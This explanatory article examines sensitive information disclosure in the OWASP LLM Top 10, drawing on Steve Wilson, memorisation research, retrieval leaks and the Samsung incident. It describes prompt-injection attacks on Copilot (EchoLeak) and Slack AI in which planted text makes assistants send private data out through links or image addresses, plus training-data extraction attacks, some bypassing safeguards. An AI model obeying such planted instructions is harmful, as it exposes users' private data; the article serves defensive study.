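# Steve Wilson on sensitive information disclosure and data leakage through large language models

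## What does Wilson mean by sensitive information disclosure, and why did it rise to second place?

Steve Wilson is a software executive who works on the security of applications built on large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on large amounts of text to generate text by predicting it. He is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security company, and wrote *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (O'Reilly, 2024). He also founded the project behind the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, which ranks the main security risks in such software. Sensitive information disclosure ranks second, up from sixth in the first edition in 2023. It occurs when an LLM application reveals personal, confidential or proprietary data, for example when a customer-service chatbot gives one customer another customer's address.

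The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit organisation that produces open guidance and tools for software security. Its community creates its Top 10 lists. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* explains that the LLM list does for LLM software what OWASP's original list does for web applications. Work on the LLM list began in spring 2023, and version 1.0 came out that August. The second edition is dated 18 November 2024, though OWASP named it the 2025 edition, and the third appeared in early August 2026. Each entry has a definition, examples, attack scenarios and preventive measures.

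Hundreds of practitioners contribute to the list, so its wording is OWASP's and only partly Wilson's. His own views appear in interviews, columns and the book. There is also a slight tension between his two roles. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is*, notes that Wilson led the 2026 edition with Rock Lambros while working for a security vendor, and advises readers to keep both facts in mind.

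### What can leak

An application sends a model a context, which is all the text the model receives for a given answer. The context usually starts with the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, followed by the conversation so far. Many business applications also add documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the context, so the model can answer from a company's files without having been trained on them. The search commonly uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a passage's meaning, to find text close in meaning to the question.

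Sensitive data can leak from the training data, the context, or what users supply. Training data leaks when a model has memorised passages, meaning it has stored them closely enough to reproduce them. Memorisation can happen in the original training or in fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. SC Media reports that the security firm Truffle Security found over 12,000 live keys and other credentials in an audit of open training datasets. The context leaks when the model repeats part of it, such as a retrieved salary file or a password that a developer left in the system prompt, to somebody who had no right to see it.

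User data is text that came from a particular person, and it can be in the training data, the context, or both. A medical note pasted into a chatbot enters the context, and if the provider later trains a model on the conversation, the note also becomes training data.

Other guidance makes similar distinctions. Android Developers' *Prevent sensitive information disclosure*, Google's advice to app makers, separates leaks of training data from leaks of details from a user's session. The Cyber Security Centre for the Isle of Man separates data that users paste in from private sources that an organisation has connected to the model. These distinctions are useful because different people control each kind of data. The model's maker picks the training data, the application's developer decides what goes into the context, and the user decides what to type.

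### How OWASP's definition changed

OWASP's 2023 entry, *LLM06*, covers applications that reveal "sensitive information, proprietary algorithms, or other confidential details through their output". OWASP gave three common causes. One was poor filtering of the model's responses. Developers now call this kind of filter a guardrail. It inspects a model's inputs or outputs and blocks or alters them. Another cause was memorisation. The third combined misinterpretation by the model, errors, and failure to scrub data.

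The attack scenarios in that entry mostly involve other people's data. In one, a user asks an ordinary question and sees someone else's details. In another, an attacker writes prompts that get past the filters and extract such details. In a third, personal data enters the model through training, which makes the other two more likely.

OWASP also described a "two-way trust boundary" between the user and the application. A trust boundary is a point where data passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees, and so must be checked. The application has to check both what the user sends to the model and what the model sends back, because it can rely on neither. OWASP treated infrastructure security as out of scope, so the 2023 category does not cover a thief who hacks into the company's database and copies it, even if the database holds chat logs.

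The context gets little attention in 2023. Retrieved documents come up only among the preventive measures, where OWASP recommends limiting access to external data sources. The same passage applies least privilege, the rule of giving each user or program only the access that its task requires, to fine-tuning: developers should not train a model on material that only senior staff may see if junior staff will use it. (Data minimisation, a term that comes up often in this field, is the neighbouring rule of giving a system only the data that its task requires.)

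The 2025 entry, OWASP's *LLM02:2025 Sensitive Information Disclosure*, is broader. It opens by placing the risk in "both the LLM and its application context", and it lists health records, financial details, legal documents and security credentials alongside personal and business data. It also includes a model maker's own secrets, such as training methods and source code. It no longer contains the phrase about a two-way trust boundary.

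OWASP added inversion attacks in 2025, in which an attacker reconstructs a model's underlying data from what the model reveals. Its example is the "Proof Pudding" attack, in which disclosed training data helped attackers copy a machine-learning model and get messages past email filters. That vulnerability has a 2019 identifier and involved email filtering, so it shows that the general technique works but is little evidence about chatbots.

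Some of the text barely changed between the two editions. In both, the first remedy is to keep user data out of the training data. Both also warn that a system prompt telling the model to withhold certain data may fail, particularly under prompt injection, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition of the category as the exposure of "confidential, regulated, privileged, or proprietary data through an unauthorized channel". "Channel" is broader than "output", the word used in 2023. Cyber Security News' *OWASP Releases GenAI LLM Top 10 2026* lists memorised training data, retrieved passages and timing side channels among the routes. In a timing side channel, an attacker learns something from how long the system takes to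 respond, even if the model outputs nothing confidential.

### From sixth to second

The table shows where each category stood in the three editions. Older names are in brackets where OWASP renamed or recast an entry.

| Category | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 8 | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 5 | 3 | 4 |
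| Data and model poisoning (training data poisoning) | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption (model denial of service) | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation (overreliance) | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (system prompt leakage) | – | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | – | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling (insecure output handling) | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Two further entries from 2023, insecure plugin design and model theft, lost their separate places in 2025.

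In Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, published when the 2025 edition came out, Wilson linked the rise to the surge in AI adoption and to a mistake by developers, who "often assume that LLMs will inherently protect private data". But he pointed to repeated incidents in which sensitive information had been unintentionally exposed "through model outputs or compromised systems".

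That last phrase is the closest Wilson comes to a definition in the interview, and it is looser than OWASP's. A compromised system is an infrastructure failure, which the 2023 entry excluded. Wilson seems to be talking about the whole product, including its databases and logs, while OWASP's entries seem to cover what the model outputs.

Of the three parts of Wilson's answer, adoption explains the move least well. Wider use of LLMs increases exposure to every risk on the list, including insecure output handling, which fell from second to fifth in the same edition. Adoption would move disclosure up the list only if the new uses involved more private data than the old ones. That is plausible, since Wilson told the same magazine that some form of RAG had become the default design for enterprise LLM applications, and the purpose of RAG is to supply a model with an organisation's own documents.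 But he was discussing a different entry and did not draw the connection himself.

The incidents are better evidence, though Wilson didn't say how many there were. The 2025 entry's reading list includes press coverage of the Samsung leak and of ChatGPT giving out sensitive data when told to repeat a word forever. The Samsung leak happened in spring 2023, before OWASP published the first edition and ranked disclosure sixth, so it cannot alone explain the rise. The repeated-word leak came later, in late 2023. Wilson described a similar shift for supply chain risks, which rose from fifth to third. He said they were mostly theoretical at the time of the first list but had since been backed by concrete cases.

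Wilson also argued that developers who believe the model will keep secrets leave out the checks needed to protect them, so leaks happen even without a clever attacker. This would be a good reason to rank the risk high in any year, but he did not claim that the belief had become more common between 2023 and 2024.

The ranking is complicated by two new entries on related risks, which OWASP added in the same edition that moved disclosure up to second. System prompt leakage, in seventh place, covers secrets in the developer's instructions. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the community had asked for this entry after incidents showed that such instructions do not stay secret. Vector and embedding weaknesses, in eighth, covers the components of RAG, including attacks that extract sensitive information from them. Wilson called this entry the biggest development in the new list and "a must-add".

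The category's wording expanded in the 2025 definition, but it is no longer the only category that covers leaks from the context. Since the 2023 text had said so little about the context, OWASP removed less than the new titles suggest. The categories also overlap. Eric (2026), a Taiwanese security blogger who checked the official document, explains in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* that in the 2026 edition, sensitive information disclosure is about the content that leaks, while hidden context exposure is about one especially common place from which it leaks. A password in a system prompt therefore belongs under both.

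For 2026, OWASP renamed system prompt leakage "hidden context exposure" and widened the entry. According to an SC Media article produced in partnership with the OWASP project, it now covers developer instructions, policy information and the descriptions of tools that an application passes to the model. The vector entry includes cases where one customer of a shared system can infer what is in another customer's documents. These two entries and sensitive information disclosure, taken together, probably give a better picture of how much weight OWASP's community gives to leaks of all kinds. Leakage had one place in ten in 2023 and has had much of three since 2025. On that reading, the jump from sixth to second slightly understates the change.

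### What the ranking rests on

The 2023 and 2025 editions rested on expert judgement. The project's leaders wrote in the 2026 document that every earlier version had been based on practitioners' opinions about what mattered most, and Wilson told ReversingLabs, a software security company, that the risks had been purely theoretical when the first list appeared. In OWASP's (2026) announcement of the new edition, he said that the 2025 list "captured what practitioners were seeing". The rise to second place therefore reflected a change in informed opinion, which may have been correct, but OWASP had no systematic record of incidents to check it against.

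For the 2026 list, according to ReversingLabs, the project team collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms caused by AI. The team then built classifiers, programs that read each record and sorted it into a category. Of these records, 6,639 (86%) held enough detail to sort. The community vote kept three-quarters of the weight in the final ranking, and the incident data got one quarter. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence the decision. The leaders kept the data's share low because they regard the list as a consensus product and did not want one noisy year of data to override that consensus.

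Disclosure stayed second. The best support so far for that ranking is that practitioners' perception of the risk closely matches the record of real incidents, as Infosecurity Magazine reports from OWASP's document. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), published by the application security toolmaker Invicti, describes disclosure as the one entry where vote and data fully agree. But the same article later says that they agree most clearly on excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs. A security executive quoted in OWASP's own announcement also gives excessive agency that distinction. It therefore seems safe to accept that vote and data agree closely on disclosure, but not that this agreement was unique.

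For other risks, the vote and the incident record gave different rankings. On incidents alone, prompt injection would have dropped out of the top ten. OWASP attributes this to a "defense effect", in which teams work hard to block injection and so fewer clean cases reach a public database. Misinformation ranked near the bottom of the vote but near the top of the incident record, and it rose two places. The defence effect is a reasonable explanation, but also a convenient one. If a low count can mean good defences and a high count means real harm, the incident data can move a risk up the list more easily than it can move down one that voters ranked highly.

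It is also not entirely clear how OWASP combined the vote with the data. If it had taken a weighted average of each risk's rank in the two, prompt injection, which ranked first in the vote and eleventh at best in the data, would have scored at least 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. A risk ranked second in both would have scored 2 and beaten it. Since prompt injection still came first, OWASP must have either combined something other than ranks, perhaps vote totals, which give more weight to a large lead, or adjusted for the defence effect.

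An entry's rank also depends on the other entries. Disclosure could have risen because leaks got worse or because people worried less about other risks. In 2025 it overtook four entries, including denial of service, which fell to tenth in its new form. Advait Patel, a security engineer, made the same point to ReversingLabs about improper output handling, which he said fell in 2026 because everything above it had become more urgent. The list doesn't show how far apart the entries are, so second place could be nearly as bad as first or far behind.

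The top two entries also differ in kind, since prompt injection is a method of attack and disclosure is a result, often of that same attack. When an attacker uses injection to pull customer records out of a chatbot, a classifier that must choose one category could reasonably file the case under either. If many such cases went under disclosure, the incident record would overstate how common disclosure is and understate injection, and part of the gap that OWASP attributes to good defences would come from how the cases were classified.

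## How do models leak what they were trained on or given to read?

In *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security*, Wilson (2024) devotes a chapter, "Can Your LLM Know Too Much?", to leakage. According to Cyber Security Summary's *The Developer's Playbook for Large Language Model Security* (2025), an apparently machine-made podcast episode about the book, the chapter names three ways a model acquires knowledge it might later disclose: training, retrieval and interaction with users. Wilson has described all three elsewhere in his own words, though not together. In a late-2024 interview, AI or Not's *Steve Wilson and Pamela Isom*, he compared a model answering from its training to a student taking a closed-book test, and one answering from retrieved documents to a student taking an open-book test. In 2023, on What's the BUZZ?'s *Secure Your LLM Against Common Vulnerabilities*,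 he described providers training on what employees had uploaded, so that "other people could access it".

User input reaches other people through the context or later training, so the mechanisms to understand are training and retrieval. The two leak data in quite different ways, and a fix for one often has no effect on the other.

### How a model memorises

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, the model is given a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens.

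Most of what a model learns in training is general, such as grammar, common facts and the usual format of a business letter. But some text has no pattern to learn. A person's name doesn't predict their phone number, so the model can only get better at predicting a passage that contains both by storing it. If the passage appears many times, training keeps adjusting the same weights in the same direction.

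The probability of producing a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so a small increase in each token's probability makes the whole passage much more likely. If a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage (roughly two sentences) a probability of 0.9, it will produce the whole passage about once in 200 attempts (0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005). At 0.99 per token, it will do so about 60% of the time.

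A model can't store everything this way. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per parameter (weight). If that rate holds for larger models, one with 70 billion parameters could store around 31 gigabytes. Meta trained its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 60 terabytes of text. At that rate, the model can't have stored most passages word for word, and the practical question is which ones it did store.

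This is also why deleting a source file doesn't remove what a model learned from it. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes training as a kind of data compression, a description cited on Inside Angle, a 3M company blog. The compressed version has no separate entry for each file. Each document's influence is spread over a huge number of weights, which are also adjusted by every other document. Deleting the file keeps it out of the next model but doesn't change the existing one. To be sure of removing the document's influence, the developer has to retrain the model without it. "Unlearning" methods, which try to cancel that influence through further training, take less computation, but it is hard to show that they have erased a passage and not just made it harder to elicit.

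### What researchers have extracted

The standard test is to give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest exactly. When researchers don't know what the training data contained, they have the model generate a lot of text and search for matches on the web.

Carlini, Tramèr, Wallace and colleagues (2021) took the second approach with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. They generated 600,000 samples, used statistical signs of memorisation to pick out 1,800, and confirmed that 604 of those came from the training data. That is about a third of the samples they picked out, but only about 0.1% of everything they generated. Of the 604, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 included contact details.

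In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2023), Carlini, Ippolito, Jagielski and colleagues studied models whose training data was public. They found that memorisation increased with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appeared in the training data, and the length of the prompt. Given 50 tokens of the original as a prompt, a six-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sampled passages exactly, and given 450 tokens it completed 65%. The researchers had deliberately included many repeated passages in the sample, so these rates don't apply to the whole dataset. They estimated that the model had memorised at least 1% of the whole dataset.

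The repeated-word leak that OWASP cites comes from Nasr, Carlini, Hayase and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. When asked to repeat a word, ChatGPT eventually stopped repeating it and produced unrelated text, some of it memorised from its training data. For about $200, the researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct training passages. Around 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information. OpenAI has since blocked the attack. The paper still matters because it showed that ChatGPT's training as a chat assistant had hidden memorised text from the usual tests without removing it.

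Later work used books, where a match is easy to check. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) directly calculated the probability that a model would complete an excerpt correctly. They could do this because anyone can download and inspect open-weight models. For 42% of the first Harry Potter book, Llama 3.1 70B had at least an even chance of completing a 50-token excerpt correctly. For *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous novel, the share was 0.13%.

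In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) then tested commercial products. They gave each model the opening of a book and repeatedly asked it to continue. The table shows how much of the first Harry Potter book they recovered almost word for word.

| Model | Share recovered | Did they have to bypass safeguards? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes |
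| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes |

The settings differed from model to model, so the results are a poor way to rank the companies, and the developers have since replaced all four models. But the results do show that extraction was still a problem in 2025, despite improvements in training since the early chatbots.

Someone whose medical record is in a training set should probably worry less than the Harry Potter figures suggest. Copies and quotations of that book are all over the web, while a medical record might appear only once. But rarity doesn't guarantee that a record won't leak. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu, Erlingsson and colleagues (2019) recovered credit card and social security numbers from a small model they had trained on the emails of Enron, the collapsed energy company.

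Fine-tuning on company records looks more like the Enron experiment than the Harry Potter example, because the dataset is small, training may go over it several times, and an attacker may know enough about a customer to write an effective opening prompt. Promptfoo's *Sensitive Information Disclosure in LLMs* also rates a model fine-tuned on customer data as far riskier when it is open to the public than when only a few authorised staff can use it.

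Gavin Klondike, a security consultant who worked on the first OWASP list, gave developers a stricter rule in 2023. A company had asked him whether it could train a model on its customers' data and still stop customer A from seeing customer B's, and he said no. On The Application Security Podcast's *OWASP Top Ten for LLM Release*, he explained that any legitimate user might obtain anything in the training data, because the model cannot tell who anyone is. This seems right as a design rule, since nobody can say in advance which records the model will keep, but it is too pessimistic about a typical record, given how little a model can store.

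### Lee Luda and the Copilot lawsuit

Wilson's book reportedly illustrates the problem with two cases. One is Lee Luda, a chatbot that the South Korean company Scatter Lab launched on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 with the persona of a 20-year-old woman. Scatter Lab built it from private conversations that people had submitted to its other apps, including Science of Love, which analysed couples' messages. Users soon noticed what looked like real people's details in the replies, including names, nicknames and home addresses, according to Cyber Security Summary.

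South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion KakaoTalk messages from some 600,000 people to develop its chatbot, Luda, without removing or encrypting names, phone numbers and addresses. The company argued that its users had agreed to a privacy policy that mentioned developing new services. The commission decided that this did not cover a chatbot and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, roughly $90,000. The podcast calls the fine substantial, but it seems small given the number of messages. The podcast also says that the company had to discontinue the service. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda in January 2021 but relaunched it in 2022 with a new model.

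The commission found that Luda answered users by selecting sentences from a database of about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. The software was sending strangers messages that real people had written, so at least some of the leaked text was probably retrieved from the database rather than memorised in training. That makes Lee Luda a weak example of a neural network reciting its training data, though it is a strong example of a company reusing private data carelessly.

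The second case is about memorisation itself. In November 2022, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, its owner Microsoft, and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, and Codex, the OpenAI model behind it. They alleged that the tools reproduced open-source code without the author credits and terms that its licences require. In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed their claim that this broke the US law against stripping copyright information, because they had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He let claims for breach of the open-source licences continue, but then paused the case so that the plaintiffs could ask the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, whether the law on copyright information requires identical copies.

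This code was already public, so Copilot revealed no secrets. The programmers complained that it copied their work without credit. A company whose private code ended up in a training set could be harmed if even one outsider saw it, credited or not. In both cases the model reproduces its training data, which is presumably why Wilson puts the lawsuit in a chapter on what models know. But a filter that blocks long exact copies would resolve much of the programmers' complaint and do little for a company whose trade secret the model paraphrases.

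### Proof Pudding

OWASP's account of Proof Pudding, the email-filter attack in its 2025 entry, differs from the original vulnerability record, CVE-2019-20634. The record concerns Proofpoint Email Protection, a spam and malware filter that wrote its scores into the headers of emails it processed. Anyone who collected enough scored emails could train a copycat classifier, study which features led to good scores, and write malicious emails that the real filter would let through.

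Proofpoint exposed its model's output, not the model's training data. The attackers made their own training data from that output. Secondary guides have spread the confusion between the two. For example, *Sensitive Information Disclosure*, an online guide to the category, cites the case under training-data extraction.

The technique partly carries over to LLMs. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka, Dvijotham and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two older OpenAI models for less than $20, using only the outputs OpenAI sold to customers. The attack exposed the developer's intellectual property rather than anyone's personal data.

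### From a company's files to an answer

With retrieval, a model can leak information it hasn't memorised. The Cloud Security Alliance gives the example of a company that builds an assistant for new employees and connects it to its internal documents. If somebody has saved a spreadsheet of salaries in one of the connected folders, the assistant could reveal those salaries to a new employee.

1. The software copies every file it can open, splits the text into short passages, and computes an embedding for each.
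2. It stores the passages and embeddings in an index.
3. A new employee asks, "What do people in my team usually earn?" The software computes an embedding for the question too.
4. It compares the question with each stored passage, commonly by the cosine of the angle between the two lists of numbers, and picks the closest few. The salary rows score highly.
5. It places those rows in the context next to the question, and the model writes a helpful and accurate answer.

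The leak happened without an attack. The software read the files with its own broad permissions in the first step, and no later step corrected that mistake. The comparison in step four measures whether a passage is relevant, and a confidential passage may be the most relevant one. Klondike said that LLMs "don't respect authorization boundaries", and Wilson made much the same point in 2025 in O'Reilly's *Securing AI with Steve Wilson*, saying that bots are bad at knowing what they should not talk about.

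Wilson likes the open-book approach because it reduces invented answers, but it also makes leaked information more likely to be accurate. A model with a salary spreadsheet in its context will usually give the right figure, while one relying on what it retained from training may well get it wrong.

Some writers nevertheless recommend RAG as a privacy measure. Inside Angle presents it as a way to avoid training on customer data, and in RSNA's *An Additional Layer of Security Against Privacy-Related Risks*, Tejas Mathai of the US National Institutes of Health describes it as an extra layer of protection for patient information. With RAG, a company can delete a document from the index, as long as it also deletes the stored passages and embeddings, and it can check a user's rights before each search. It can do neither with a model's weights. But a company that skips the checks may be worse off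 than it was without RAG, because the assistant will search every folder for anyone who asks.

Company data is exposed in a second way, even when the answer goes to the right person. In most companies the model runs on someone else's computers, so every prompt and every retrieval sends data outside the company, as the AI architect Sathiesh Veera told SE Radio. A contract can limit what the vendor does with that data, but it won't stop an attack on the assistant itself.

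### Microsoft Copilot and Slack

Those attacks work because retrieval also brings in text from outsiders. In the conference talk *Building Secure AI Agents*, Wilson (2025) gave two examples. In the first, an attacker sends an email with hidden instructions to someone who uses Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot reads the email, collects the contents of the victim's OneDrive folder and sends them to the attacker. Wilson added that whenever Microsoft fixes one version of the attack, somebody finds another.

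The published research supports the second claim better than the first. In August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that a malicious email could make Copilot search the victim's other messages and hide what it found inside a link. The victim still had to click the link. Microsoft had fixed the problem by the time he published.

In June 2025 the company Aim Security described EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that could be exploited without the victim clicking anything. The attacker's email sat in the victim's mailbox until the victim asked Copilot a related question. Copilot then retrieved the email into its context alongside the victim's own documents, and instructions in the email made it put sensitive details in the address of an image. When the victim's software loaded the image, it sent those details to the attacker. Microsoft rated the flaw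 critical, fixed it on its own servers and said that no customer had been affected.

EchoLeak could expose whatever Copilot had retrieved for that question, which might include emails, chats and files. That is serious, but much less than an entire OneDrive in a zip file, which was Wilson's simplification for an audience. Developers should rely on the narrower, documented version.

Wilson's other example was Slack, Salesforce's workplace chat service. He said people had shown they could use its AI agents to get data out of private channels. The closest published match is an August 2024 demonstration by the security firm PromptArmor on Slack AI, a search and summary feature. The attacker, who had an account in the same workspace, posted instructions for Slack AI in a public channel. Another user then asked Slack AI about a password-like key she had saved in a private channel. The search found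 both messages, as it was meant to, and Slack AI produced an answer with a link that would send the key to the attacker if she clicked it.

Slack first told PromptArmor that searching public channels was intended behaviour. It later released a patch, described the circumstances as very limited, and said it had no evidence that anyone had accessed customer data without permission.

In both products, the assistant retrieved only documents that the victim was entitled to see. Checking access rights before the search would therefore not have stopped either attack, though it would have protected the salary spreadsheet. The attacks worked because private data and a stranger's instructions were in the same context, and the assistant had a way to send information out.

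Wilson writes in his book that most real-world LLM-related breaches involve some form of prompt injection. The Copilot and Slack cases only weakly support this, since researchers staged both attacks and neither vendor reported a real theft. Real people did lose their privacy in the Lee Luda case, but its users were just chatting, not injecting prompts.

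## What did the Samsung leak show about data that users type in?

In March 2023, employees in Samsung Electronics' chip division pasted source code and the text of a meeting into ChatGPT. The case became the standard warning about data that users type in, but many retellings go beyond the established facts.

### What happened

Most of the detail comes from the business magazine Economist Korea. Jeong (2023), in *Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*, reported there on 30 March that Samsung had been blocking ChatGPT at its workplaces for fear of leaks. The chip division lifted its block on 11 March so that staff could keep up with the technology, and sent round a notice telling them to be careful and enter no private information. Within 20 days, Samsung had found three incidents:

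- An employee hit an error in a program that downloads measurement data about chip-making equipment, pasted in all of the source code and asked for a fix.
- Another pasted in code for identifying defective equipment and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- A third recorded a meeting on a smartphone, turned the recording into text with Naver Clova, an app from a Korean internet company, and asked ChatGPT to write the minutes.

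The meeting may therefore have reached two outside companies, though CIO Dive's summary of the same report leaves Naver out.

As an emergency measure, Samsung limited each prompt to 1,024 bytes, roughly 25 lines of code or 340 Korean characters in the usual encoding. The limit made it tedious to paste a whole program, but a password or a customer's details would still fit easily.

A month later, on 28 April, Samsung sent a memo announcing a ban to a different division, Device eXperience (DX), which makes phones and home appliances. *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* (Kim, 2023) reports that the memo barred staff from using ChatGPT, Google Bard and Bing's chatbot at work, and from typing work-related information into such tools elsewhere. Samsung called the ban temporary while it prepared a secure way to use them. Jeong had written in March that DX still prohibited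 ChatGPT, so the memo may have mostly extended an existing rule to other AI tools.

Reports differ on what the chip division did. Company officials told Kim that the division was sharply limiting its use of these tools but not banning them entirely. Jo (2023), in *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak*, reported that the division had told staff to stop using them for work.

Samsung declined to confirm the incidents to Jeong. But a Bloomberg report carried by The Japan Times (2023) described a memo in which Samsung acknowledged that engineers had uploaded internal source code, so the code leaks are better documented than the meeting leak. SC Media dates the case to 2022, which can't be right, since the chip division didn't allow ChatGPT until March 2023.

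### Sent, stored, used for training, shown to others

Accounts of the Samsung leak often merge four events: a user sends data to a provider, the provider stores it, the provider trains a model on it, and another user sees it. The evidence for each is very different.

| Event | Evidence |
| --- | --- |
| Sent to OpenAI | Documented: Samsung acknowledged it for the source code |
| Stored by OpenAI | Very likely: this was how ChatGPT normally worked, and Samsung warned its staff about it |
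| Used for training | Unknown: OpenAI's terms allowed it, but nobody has shown that it happened |
| Shown to another user | No known case: Jo wrote in May 2023 that it was unclear |

The security vendor UpGuard (2026) nevertheless writes that the material became part of a public model's training data "the moment they hit send". But sending a message doesn't change a model's weights. A developer trains the model later, on data it has selected. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 768* records only that ChatGPT "allegedly retained" the data. Even if OpenAI trained on Samsung's code, a model seldom memorises a passage that appears only once in its training data.

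Storage is probably a bigger worry than training, because stored conversations can reach other people even if no model is trained on them. Cloudflare reports that a bug showed some ChatGPT users parts of other users' conversations in the same month as the Samsung incidents. No report connects that bug to Samsung. UpGuard lists two later examples. In August 2025, conversations that ChatGPT users had shared by link appeared in search results, because the users had left a box ticked without understanding it. In the other example, a contractor who reviewed chat logs for Meta found unredacted personal details in up to 70% of them.

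Amazon's experience is the closest thing to a case of user data coming back out through training. UpGuard reports that an Amazon lawyer warned staff in 2023 that ChatGPT's answers already closely resembled internal material. Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*, notes that Amazon was issuing such warnings by January. The resemblance is weak evidence that ChatGPT had been trained on Amazon's data, because ChatGPT was then about two months old, which left little time for anyone's pasted code to go through training, and code written for similar purposes tends to look alike.

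### What providers may do with the data

In early 2023, OpenAI reserved the right to train on what people typed into ChatGPT. Users could opt out by filling in a separate form, according to IT Brew's *Generative AI data leaks are a serious problem, experts say*. Gizmodo's *Oops* quotes OpenAI's warning to users that it was "not able to delete specific prompts". In late April, OpenAI announced a setting in ChatGPT for opting out of training and said it would opt business subscribers out automatically.

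OpenAI already had different terms for software developers. From 1 March 2023, ten days before Samsung's chip division allowed ChatGPT, OpenAI stopped training by default on data sent through its API, the interface that lets other programs use its models. Those terms didn't cover engineers who pasted code into the ordinary ChatGPT website.

By 2025 this split was standard. OpenAI could train on conversations from free and personal paid accounts unless the user opted out, but by default it didn't train on data from business accounts or the API. Anthropic hadn't trained on consumer chats by default, but in August 2025 it began asking consumers for permission to do so. It said it would keep chats for up to five years if the user agreed and for 30 days if the user declined. The change didn't apply to business customers. An employee who pays for a personal subscription is still covered by consumer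 terms.

A promise not to train on users' data also doesn't guarantee that the data will be deleted. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. The order exempted ChatGPT Enterprise, and OpenAI's duty to keep new conversations ended that September. A user who deleted a chat that summer could reasonably have believed it was gone, even though OpenAI may still have had it.

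### Does the case fit the category?

In his 2023 warning on What's the BUZZ?, Wilson moved directly from employees uploading data to models training on it and other people getting access to it. That sequence is possible, but for Samsung only the upload is established. He separates the steps better in a later podcast interview, Alice's *Securing Agentic AI*. He doesn't mention Samsung there, but he describes having Exabeam's finance and legal chiefs check what data each AI vendor keeps and what it uses the data for.

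OWASP's category mainly concerns what a model reveals, so the Samsung case fits it badly. As far as anyone knows, ChatGPT gave Samsung's code back only to the engineers who had pasted it in, and a guardrail on its output would have had nothing to block. The 2026 definition, which covers exposure through an "unauthorized channel", fits only slightly better, because Samsung had authorised the channel and the engineers broke its rules by the content they pasted into it.

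The case is therefore poor evidence that models disclose secrets, and it shouldn't count for much in an argument for ranking the category second. It is more useful as a warning to the developers Wilson writes for. Like OpenAI, they will have users who type secrets into their products, and they will be responsible for storing those secrets. SC Media's *OWASP’s playbook for preventing AI data leaks* recommends that companies train users not to enter sensitive data, and that providers disclose what they store or train on and offer an opt-out. Samsung's experience suggests that warning users is the weakest of these measures, since three employees in the chip division pasted in confidential material after the division had warned its staff.

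### How often staff do this

The early figures came from Cyberhaven, which sells software for tracking and blocking data leaks. It monitored what its customers' employees pasted into ChatGPT. ISACA's *Using Security Controls to Mitigate Privacy Risk When Employees Use ChatGPT* cites Cyberhaven's 2023 finding that 11% of the material was sensitive. Cyberhaven's 2025 report, based on the AI use of about seven million workers, put the share at 34.8%. Part of that rise could come from companies giving staff tools approved for confidential data, because sensitive data pasted into an approved business account still counts toward the total.

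Harmonic Security, which sells similar controls, examined a million prompts and 20,000 uploaded files from its customers between April and June 2025. It classified 4.4% of the prompts and 22% of the files as containing sensitive information. The higher rate for files makes sense, because a file usually holds much more text than a prompt, and whoever uploads it may not have read all of it. Samsung's limit on prompt length therefore probably wouldn't help much today unless it covered attachments.

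Surveys rely on what people report, so they can cover tools that employers can't monitor. The Cloud Security Alliance cites a survey of 7,000 people in which about 38% of employees reported sharing confidential data with AI platforms. This figure can't be compared with those from Cyberhaven and Harmonic, which measured shares of material rather than of people. Respondents also decide what counts as confidential, and some may not want to admit to sharing it.

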